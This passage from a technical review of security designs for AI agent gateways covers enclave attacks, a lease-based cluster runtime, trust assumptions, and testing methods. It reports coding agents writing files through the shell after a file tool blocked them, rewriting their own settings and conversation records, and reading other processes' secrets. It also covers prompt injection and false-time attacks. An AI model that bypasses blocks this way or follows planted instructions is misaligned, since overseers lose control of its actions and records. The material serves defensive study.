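Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update. The weakness came from a decision to support more memory. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and the server version gives up some of that protection to support up to a terabyte.

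The equipment is now too cheap to deter attackers, so the security of an enclave depends on who can open the server. This may be an acceptable risk for a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider, because an outside hacker cannot fit a circuit board in the provider's data centre. The risk is more serious for AEGIS's main purpose, because a malicious gateway operator who owns the server has the physical access these attacks require. A gateway's customers should therefore also verify where the enclave runs. Chuang and colleagues describe doing this by checking that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only particular processors in known locations. Neither group of researchers reports an attack on the Nitro platform that AEGIS uses.

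Some attacks on enclaves need no physical access. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered memory, in 2023. It also lists a flaw that Google found in AMD's processors in 2025, which let an attacker load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. Vendors can often correct such flaws with updates, so a client should also check that the attested platform is up to date.

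If the processor in the tool gateway's server is compromised, the company loses everything it would lose to a hostile kernel there, and an enclave on that processor may fail too. Log entries anchored earlier and the limits at outside services remain, because both depend on other machines.

### A cluster runtime that assumes the gateway host is lost

Metere's October 2026 design assumes that an attacker may control the gateway host. It is for computing clusters, groups of machines that scientists use for large simulations. An agent on such a cluster can start a job that runs for days on thousands of processors, so a check at the start is not enough.

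The design does have such a check, a launch gate that compares each command with a fixed policy and refuses any command it cannot fully interpret. In tests with agents driven by a real model, the gate refused all 24 launches that planted instructions had ordered and allowed all 108 others. But Metere assumes that an attacker who takes over the gateway host can remove the gate. Control over running jobs therefore depends on other machines:

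1. Each machine has a small hardware device that holds a signing key. The key never leaves the device.
2. Every process in a job has a supervisor, which regularly sends a message signed by the device. The message reports whether the device has detected tampering.
3. A group of coordinators checks the message and grants the process a lease, which is permission to continue for a few seconds.
4. If the lease runs out, the supervisor pauses the process. If the device reports tampering, the supervisor kills it.

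The coordinators have to agree on each lease. With n coordinators, a decision needs the signatures of

q = n − ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋

of them, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Any two groups of that size have at least 2q − n members in common. With four coordinators, q is 3 and the overlap is 2. Two contradictory decisions could therefore both pass only if at least two coordinators signed both, and their signatures would prove it. An attacker who controls one coordinator cannot grant a lease alone.

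Metere ran twelve attacks against a running 16-process simulation. When two of the four coordinators stopped, all 16 processes paused 3.2 seconds later and resumed after the coordinators returned. When two coordinators used their real keys to sign contradictory decisions, the others expelled them and the job continued. When two refused to cooperate, the job stopped. The design gives up availability to keep control, so an attacker who has compromised two coordinators can halt the work but cannot obtain a false lease.

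In a separate test, Metere unplugged the hardware device. The first process stopped after about 0.3 seconds, and all the others stopped too, because they depended on the same device.

### What the cluster runtime has to trust

The design replaces trust in one gateway host with trust in the devices, in enough of the coordinators and in the supervisors. Metere excludes physical attacks on the devices. An attacker who controls a host cannot copy the device's key, but can make the device sign messages while it is attached. The device also signs a log of its own use once a second. If it will sign any value it receives, an attacker could presumably make it sign a rewritten log, so a copy of the log is still needed elsewhere.

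The supervisors are the weakest of the three. They run under the same user account as the job, which makes the system easy to install but lets a hostile program in that account stop its own supervisor. The program then keeps running without a lease. The coordinators eventually remove it from their list, but nothing pauses it. Running the supervisors under a separate account would fix this, but it requires extra privileges that are hard to get on many clusters.

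The gateway host also holds the operator's credentials for the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. An attacker who controls the host could presumably use those credentials to submit a new job directly, without the launch gate or any supervisor. Metere leaves jobs launched outside the agent's command tool to other controls, and none of the twelve attacks tests this case. The evidence that the design survives the loss of the gateway host therefore covers only jobs already under supervision.

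The tests are also limited because all the coordinators and processes ran on one computer with one device. They show that the protocol reacts correctly when individual programs fail or misbehave, but not that the coordinators would fail independently in practice. A compromised kernel on that computer would have controlled every coordinator. Metere's company sells the device, so independent tests on a real cluster would be especially useful.

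A cluster could prevent unsupervised jobs by having the scheduler accept only jobs that the coordinators have approved. Metere avoids this approach because it would require changing the scheduler, and administrators are reluctant to modify production systems.

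## What must a deployment assume, and how can each assumption be checked?

Every gateway design moves trust from some components to others. Its threat model lists what the attacker can do, which components must behave correctly and which attacks the designer has left out. A company that installs the gateway relies on these assumptions, so it needs to check whether they hold on its own machines.

### What eight designs trust

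Governed MCP, KAIROS, AgentKernel, aiAuthZ and AGATE make different assumptions, as do three other systems that build checks into the software around the agent. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that write new tools and install skills while they work. An agent can gain new actions to request this way without gaining permission to carry them out. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that developers embed in their own applications. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding application authorises or refuses it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a set of packages that add policy checks to agents, and Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) assesses the toolkit against a public list of risks.

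| Design | Agent's model | Machine the agent runs on | Other things it must trust | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governed MCP, from Son | Distrusts, even if poisoned in training | Must trust the kernel | The separate model that judges calls | Kernel exploits and hardware tampering |
| KAIROS, from Hempel and colleagues | Distrusts | Distrusts the inside of the virtual machine; must trust the rest | The provider not to work with the attacker | Escape from the virtual machine, covert channels, harm through reply text |
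| AgentKernel, from Zou and colleagues | Keeps its checks outside the model's context | Must trust the ordinary kernel | A remote registry that issues identities | Low-level isolation, which it leaves to the ordinary kernel |
| aiAuthZ, from Kodathala | Distrusts | Distrusts | The gateway host, its master key and the users' keys | A compromised gateway host; the provider's conduct |
| *AGATE* | Treats as fallible | Must trust the parts that intercept calls and deliver approvals | The operator's declarations and its own stored records | Outsiders who can alter those parts |
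| Agentao, from Jin and colleagues | Treats its output as proposals | Relies on the application that contains it | Secure tools and a careful policy | Formal safety guarantees |
| Agent libOS, from Zhang | Distrusts | Must trust the operating system and the Python interpreter | Storage, human approvers and accepted tool providers | What a permitted recipient does with data |
| Agent Governance Toolkit, from Microsoft | Checks its actions, not its training | Runs in the same process as the agent | Whoever connects its checks to the agent | The training pipeline and model theft |

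None of the eight defences relies on the agent's model to follow the rules. They differ most in how much of the agent's machine they trust. Only aiAuthZ treats the whole machine as hostile. KAIROS places its trust boundary at the edge of the virtual machine, and the other six depend on the agent's kernel, its runtime or the application around it. Microsoft's toolkit has the least separation. Its documentation, as quoted by Zou and colleagues, describes "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

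Although aiAuthZ does not trust the agent's machine, it still relies on many assumptions. Kodathala also assumes that users received their keys over a safe channel, that encryption protects the traffic between runtime and gateway, and that all copies of the gateway share one store of used nonces. A company could easily break the last assumption by accident if it started a second copy of the gateway to handle more traffic and gave it a separate store. An attacker who had captured a signed message could then send it to the second copy, which would accept it for up to five minutes because it had never received that nonce.

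The designs also make different assumptions about the user. Hempel and colleagues focus on the case where the person who sets the task also runs the monitor. *AGATE* considers a second attacker, a user who deliberately gives the agent a harmful task. An operator can defend against this by ignoring the user's own approvals and accepting only permissions declared in advance. The developer's company can do this because it writes the policy, while she gives the instructions. Someone who runs an agent at home fills both roles, so the separation doesn't help them.

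Another difference is that Son excludes attacks that change something between the check and the action. For example, a gateway may approve a write to a harmless file, and another program may replace that file with a link to a sensitive one before the tool opens it. Son says this cannot happen while a single agent performs one step at a time, but it can when several agents work at once.

The protection a design gives can depend on the agent runtime. *AGATE* connects to three runtimes through adapters. The gate enforces its verdict if the runtime lets the adapter block a call, but can only record the problem if the runtime just reports calls. A company therefore has to write down the assumptions for its own installation rather than copy them from the paper.

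### A register for the developer's company

A register of assumptions has one row for each assumption that must be true. The evidence column gives a reason to believe the assumption, such as a firewall's settings. The test is an attempt to make the assumption fail, for example by sending traffic that the firewall should block. The final column lists events that make an old result unreliable.

| Assumption | Component | Evidence | Test that would expose its failure | Damage if it is false | When to check again |
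|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routing:** the agent can reach the ticket and email systems only through the tool gateway | Network rules and runtime settings | Firewall rules; a check of the runtime's configuration | From a shell in the virtual machine, contact the email service directly and look up an unapproved DNS name | The policy does not apply to the path the agent uses | New tool, runtime update or network change |
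| **Host separation:** the gateway shares no hardware, administrator accounts or writable storage with the agent | Gateway server and developer's computer | Inventory of machines and accounts | Try every login found on the developer's computer against the gateway server | An attacker on the agent host can reach the policy and every credential | Server move, new administrator or new backup system |
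| **Kernel:** nobody has compromised the kernels or hypervisors that the gateway and monitor rely on | Both hosts | Current patches; attestation if an enclave is in use | Examine a copy of the disk from another machine; no test is conclusive | Exposed credentials, altered verdicts and false log entries | New kernel or hypervisor flaw; unexplained crash |
| **Gateway release:** the installed program matches source code that someone has reviewed | LiteLLM and the tool gateway | Exact version, hash and build record | Rebuild from source and compare; run the release in isolation with bait credentials | The attacker gets the stored credentials and any traffic in plain text | Every release; any attack on a dependency |
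| **Credentials:** the agent can use company credentials only through the broker, and each permits only what the task needs | Broker, repository and outside services | List of secrets and their permissions | Search the virtual machine for working secrets; use the gateway's email credential to write to an outside test address | Direct access to a service without any policy check | New integration, suspected leak or revoked key |
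| **Tool servers:** the ticket and email servers do only what they declare | Both servers | Reviewed code and fixed versions | Compare the message that reaches the email service with the call the gateway approved | Data leaves inside permitted calls | New version or changed tool description; at fixed intervals for servers that a vendor runs |
| **Model origin:** nobody has trained the model to attack its users | Base model and fine-tuned version | Publisher's account of the data and the base model | Replace the model with a script that attempts every forbidden effect; this tests the limits, not the model | Any combination of permitted effects, including flawed code | New model version or further training |
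| **Provider:** it does not misuse the company's code or alter the model's answers | Model provider | Contract, audit reports and attestation if available | Put a bait credential in the repository and watch for its use; compare both sides' request records | Leaked source code; altered commands reach the shell | New provider, new terms or reported breach |
| **Clock:** the gateway has the correct time and the agent cannot change it | Gateway server and its time source | Authenticated time synchronisation | Send a signed request that is more than five minutes old; on a test copy, set the clock back and replay a used one | The gateway accepts old requests or expired permissions | Restored backup or new time source |

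No test can confirm the table's assumptions about the kernel, model or provider, because each can appear normal during a test and still be harmful. The company has to rely on indirect evidence for these three and limit the damage they could cause.

The tool-server test is useful but incomplete, because a malicious email server could deliver the test message normally and copy only messages with attachments. The company should therefore compare a sample of real messages as well. It should also record where each server runs, because, as Zhang points out, a local MCP server can run as native code under the host account. If the ticket server ran this way on the developer's computer, it could read her files directly without any request reaching the tool gateway.

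### Tests that can detect a failure

A badly designed test can pass even when the control is broken. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Some runs used the same real model for all three products. In others, a script issued the tool calls, which showed whether the software would block an action regardless of what a model chose to do.

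The difference was clear in tests of access to an internal web server. A scripted shell command reached the server under all three products. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached it in all five runs, Gemini CLI's agent reached it in one, and Claude Code's agent never tried. Someone who tested only Claude Code with a real model might have concluded that it blocked the connection, although it would not have stopped a model that tried. The routing test in the register should therefore use a script.

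Testing a single tool can also mislead. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the agent's working directory, even in a mode that skips approval prompts. In all five real-model runs of that test, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. In the same mode, all three agents could rewrite their own settings files. Li and colleagues showed that the files were writable, but did not show that the products then adopted the changes. If the developer's runtime behaves similarly, an agent could undo the settings the company checked, so a change to the settings file should trigger a new check.

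Several mistakes in the experiments at first produced false results, and a company could easily repeat them:

- Two agents used a web tool that refused to contact the internal test server. No content arrived, so the search for leftover content passed without testing anything. A tester has to confirm that the action took place before counting the result.
- One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the product had refused. A tester should inspect the file or the email account and not rely on the tool's message.
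- The researchers added a false record to a saved conversation, and all three products ignored it because its format was wrong. With the correct format, all three loaded it as a message from the user. A test needs a version of the attack that would work if the control were missing.

In the last experiment, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own conversation records when run without approval prompts. When the company investigates an incident, such records are therefore poor evidence of what the developer requested. aiAuthZ's signed messages are better evidence, provided the developer's key is safe.

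The credential search has to include programs that are already running. Under all three products, a process could read the environment variables of another process run by the same user account, and these settings often contain passwords. When the researchers asked each agent five times to read such a secret, Codex CLI printed it every time, Claude Code four times, and Gemini CLI never. A password that the developer gives only to her test program may therefore be available to her agent too.

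A company should also test what happens when a control breaks. Li and colleagues simulated five failures of the language models that review actions in Claude Code and Codex CLI, including malformed answers, dropped connections and a model that never replied. Both products blocked the action in every case, after one to three minutes of retries. To test the tool gateway in the same way, a company can switch off the policy database on a test copy and check that the gateway refuses a call the policy would normally allow.

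The emergency controls also need to be tested. When the researchers stopped a background task in Claude Code, it reported success, but the process kept running. To confirm that a key has been revoked, someone has to try logging in with it and fail. This test would have caught the master key that LiteLLM had flagged in May 2026 but never revoked.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Li and colleagues repeated most real-model tests only five times. If an event happens in five out of five runs, a standard statistical interval puts its true rate at 57% or higher. The same calculation shows how little a few clean runs prove. If an attack fails in all n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval for its success rate is

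3.84 / (n + 3.84).

This gives 43% for five runs, 11% for 30 and 3.7% for 100. The runs also have to resemble the attacks that matter, because a hundred failed runs of one attack provide little information about a different one.

Repeating a test is most useful when a model's behaviour affects the result. A firewall rule usually produces the same result each time, so the company should focus on testing different routes, such as DNS, a second network connection and an old access token.

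Zhang similarly warns that a refusal proves only that the runtime refused one request, not that every other way of causing the same effect is closed. Even a thousand refused emails in the gateway's log would not show whether the agent has another route to the email service.

### Controls that nobody has connected

Microsoft's assessment of version 1.1.0 of the toolkit, as of April 2026, illustrates why a list of features is weak evidence. Microsoft describes it as an internal assessment, not an independent audit, and concludes that the toolkit only partly addresses nine of ten risks and does not address the tenth, model theft.

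In six of the ten categories, the toolkit can detect problems, but its usual enforcement path does not run the detector or act on the results. The rate limiter uses a sound algorithm, but no adapter calls it. A budget tracker warns when an agent uses too many tokens but never stops the agent. A scanner can detect a changed tool description, but the toolkit's MCP gateway does not run the scanner when a call arrives. The kill switch works only when a person triggers it. One adapter, for the Microsoft Agent Framework, does connect some detectors to enforcement.

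The MCP gateway itself is stronger. It applies lists of permitted and forbidden tools, checks arguments, limits the number of calls and can require human approval. If one of these checks fails with an error, the gateway blocks the call. But its default log stores the full arguments of every call, including any passwords. Microsoft says data could leak through this log and makes fixing it a priority.

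The company can find disconnected controls by triggering each one on purpose. If its policy allows ten ticket updates a minute, it should send eleven in one minute and confirm that the ticket system received only ten. The search for stray credentials should also cover the gateway's logs and every monitoring system that receives a copy of them.

### A false time from a tool

Agents often receive the date as text, so an attacker may be able to supply a false one. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested this in two ways.

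In the first test, a note contained a false date. One task involved renewing a certificate, and the other a change freeze, when nobody may release new software. The false date did not change the agents' decisions in any of 30 runs, because they checked the computer's clock with a shell command.

Next, a tool returned a false time, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs across the three products. In 15 control runs with the true time, the agents used the correct date. The products did not require a second source to confirm the tool's answer, and an agent without a shell may not have one.

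Suppose the company forbids its agents from closing certain tickets until a change freeze ends on Friday. If the rule is only in the prompt, a malicious ticket server could report that it is already Saturday, and the agent might close a ticket early. If the tool gateway applies the rule using its own clock, the false report doesn't affect its decision.

The experiment tested the agents' beliefs about time, not gateway clocks. If the gateway's clock drifted by more than aiAuthZ's 300-second window, someone would probably notice quickly, because the gateway would refuse legitimate requests.

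A deliberate change could be harder to notice. Suppose an attacker captures a message signed at 10:00, and the gateway deletes the message's nonce some time after the message expires. If the attacker later sets the gateway's clock back to 10:02, the message looks recent again, and the gateway may no longer have the nonce stored. Kodathala does not report a test of this attack. The company could try it on a copy of the gateway, and it should prevent the agent from controlling the real server's time source.

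Other controls also depend on the clock. *AGATE* lets approvals expire, Agent libOS can put an end date on permissions, and a package server needs the date to enforce a waiting period. A wrong clock can therefore weaken several protections at once and make the log misleading about the order of events.

### The effect of a false assumption

A simple formula shows why a low attack rate in a benchmark may say little about the risk of a real installation. Let r be the attack success rate when all the assumptions hold, s the rate when one fails, and p the chance that an assumption is false. The overall rate is

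S = (1 − p)r + ps.

Take KAIROS's 2.7% on AgentDojo as r, and suppose that every attack succeeds if an assumption fails, so that s is 100%. With p at 5%, the result is

S = 0.95 × 0.027 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0757, or about 7.6%.

The 5% is invented for illustration. About two thirds of the total comes from the false assumption, and the rest from attacks that get past a working defence.

| Change | r | p | s | S |
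|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 5% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Halve the benchmark rate | 1.35% | 5% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Halve the chance of a false assumption | 2.7% | 2.5% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Halve the damage from a false assumption | 2.7% | 5% | 50% | 5.1% |

Halving p reduces S more than halving r whenever ps is greater than r. In the example, ps is 5% and r is 2.7%, so checking the installation helps more than improving the policy. If p were 1%, S would start at 3.7%, and halving r would reduce it to 2.3%, while halving p would reduce it only to 3.2%.

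The company can lower s by setting limits at the outside services, because these limits still work after the gateway fails. For example, the email service can reject recipients outside the company.

The register has nine assumptions, and small doubts add up. If each had a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was false would be

1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%.

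Failures are often connected. An attacker who compromises the gateway's kernel can also take its credentials and change its clock, so one event may break three assumptions. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these failures would wrongly treat them as independent.

None of these results is a forecast of whether an attacker will succeed against the developer's company this year. Nobody has measured p for her company, and 2.7% is the share of a fixed set of simulated attacks that succeeded. For authorization, Hempel and colleagues also assume that the agent follows planted instructions but does not deliberately disguise data to hide its source. A backdoored model might disguise data this way, and r could then be much higher even though the virtual machine still confines the agent. Real attackers also look for the weakest point, and if they can find the false assumption, an average over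 sound and broken installations will understate the danger to the broken ones.

### The register and the OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit, publishes widely used lists of software risks. Microsoft's assessment cites the 2025 edition of the list for LLM applications but uses the ten categories of the 2023 edition. The 2025 edition renumbers several risks and adds two, system prompt leakage and weaknesses in the databases that help a model retrieve text.

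The closest matches between the older categories and the company's register are as follows:

| Row in the register | Closest OWASP category |
|---|---|
| Routing | Excessive agency |
| Host separation | None |
| Kernel | None |
| Gateway release | Supply-chain vulnerabilities |
| Credentials | Sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency |
| Tool servers | Insecure plugin design; supply-chain vulnerabilities |
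| Model origin | Training data poisoning; supply-chain vulnerabilities |
| Provider | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Clock | None |

OWASP's categories describe attacks on an application, while the register lists what must be true for a particular defence to work. Prompt injection comes first on OWASP's list but has no row in the register, because the gateway's design assumes that some injections will succeed against the model.

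Two risks on the list are worth adding to the register. One is denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system or runs up its costs. The developer's agent cannot update tickets while the gateway is down, so the company should decide in advance how long an outage it can tolerate and who may approve an emergency route. The other is overreliance. For example, the developer might believe a false report and delete a useful security test herself, and no row in the register covers her judgement.

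Neither addition covers altered records. Kodathala compared attacks from a study of live agents with public classifications from OWASP, MITRE and Cisco, and found that none has a category for tampering with records or denying an action afterwards. Jin and colleagues do list this threat, which they describe as a host that cannot determine which call caused a failure. The company could add a row for the log. The evidence would be a copy of the latest hash on another machine, and the test would be a deliberate edit to a test log.

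Li and colleagues found a similar gap for time, which had no category in the agent-security classifications they examined. They noticed it because they worked from a list of operating-system functions instead of a list of known attacks. The kernel and host-separation rows belong to ordinary server security, and a team that reviews only the AI application may leave them to someone else. Such a team could check every OWASP category without learning that the agent and the gateway run on the same hypervisor.
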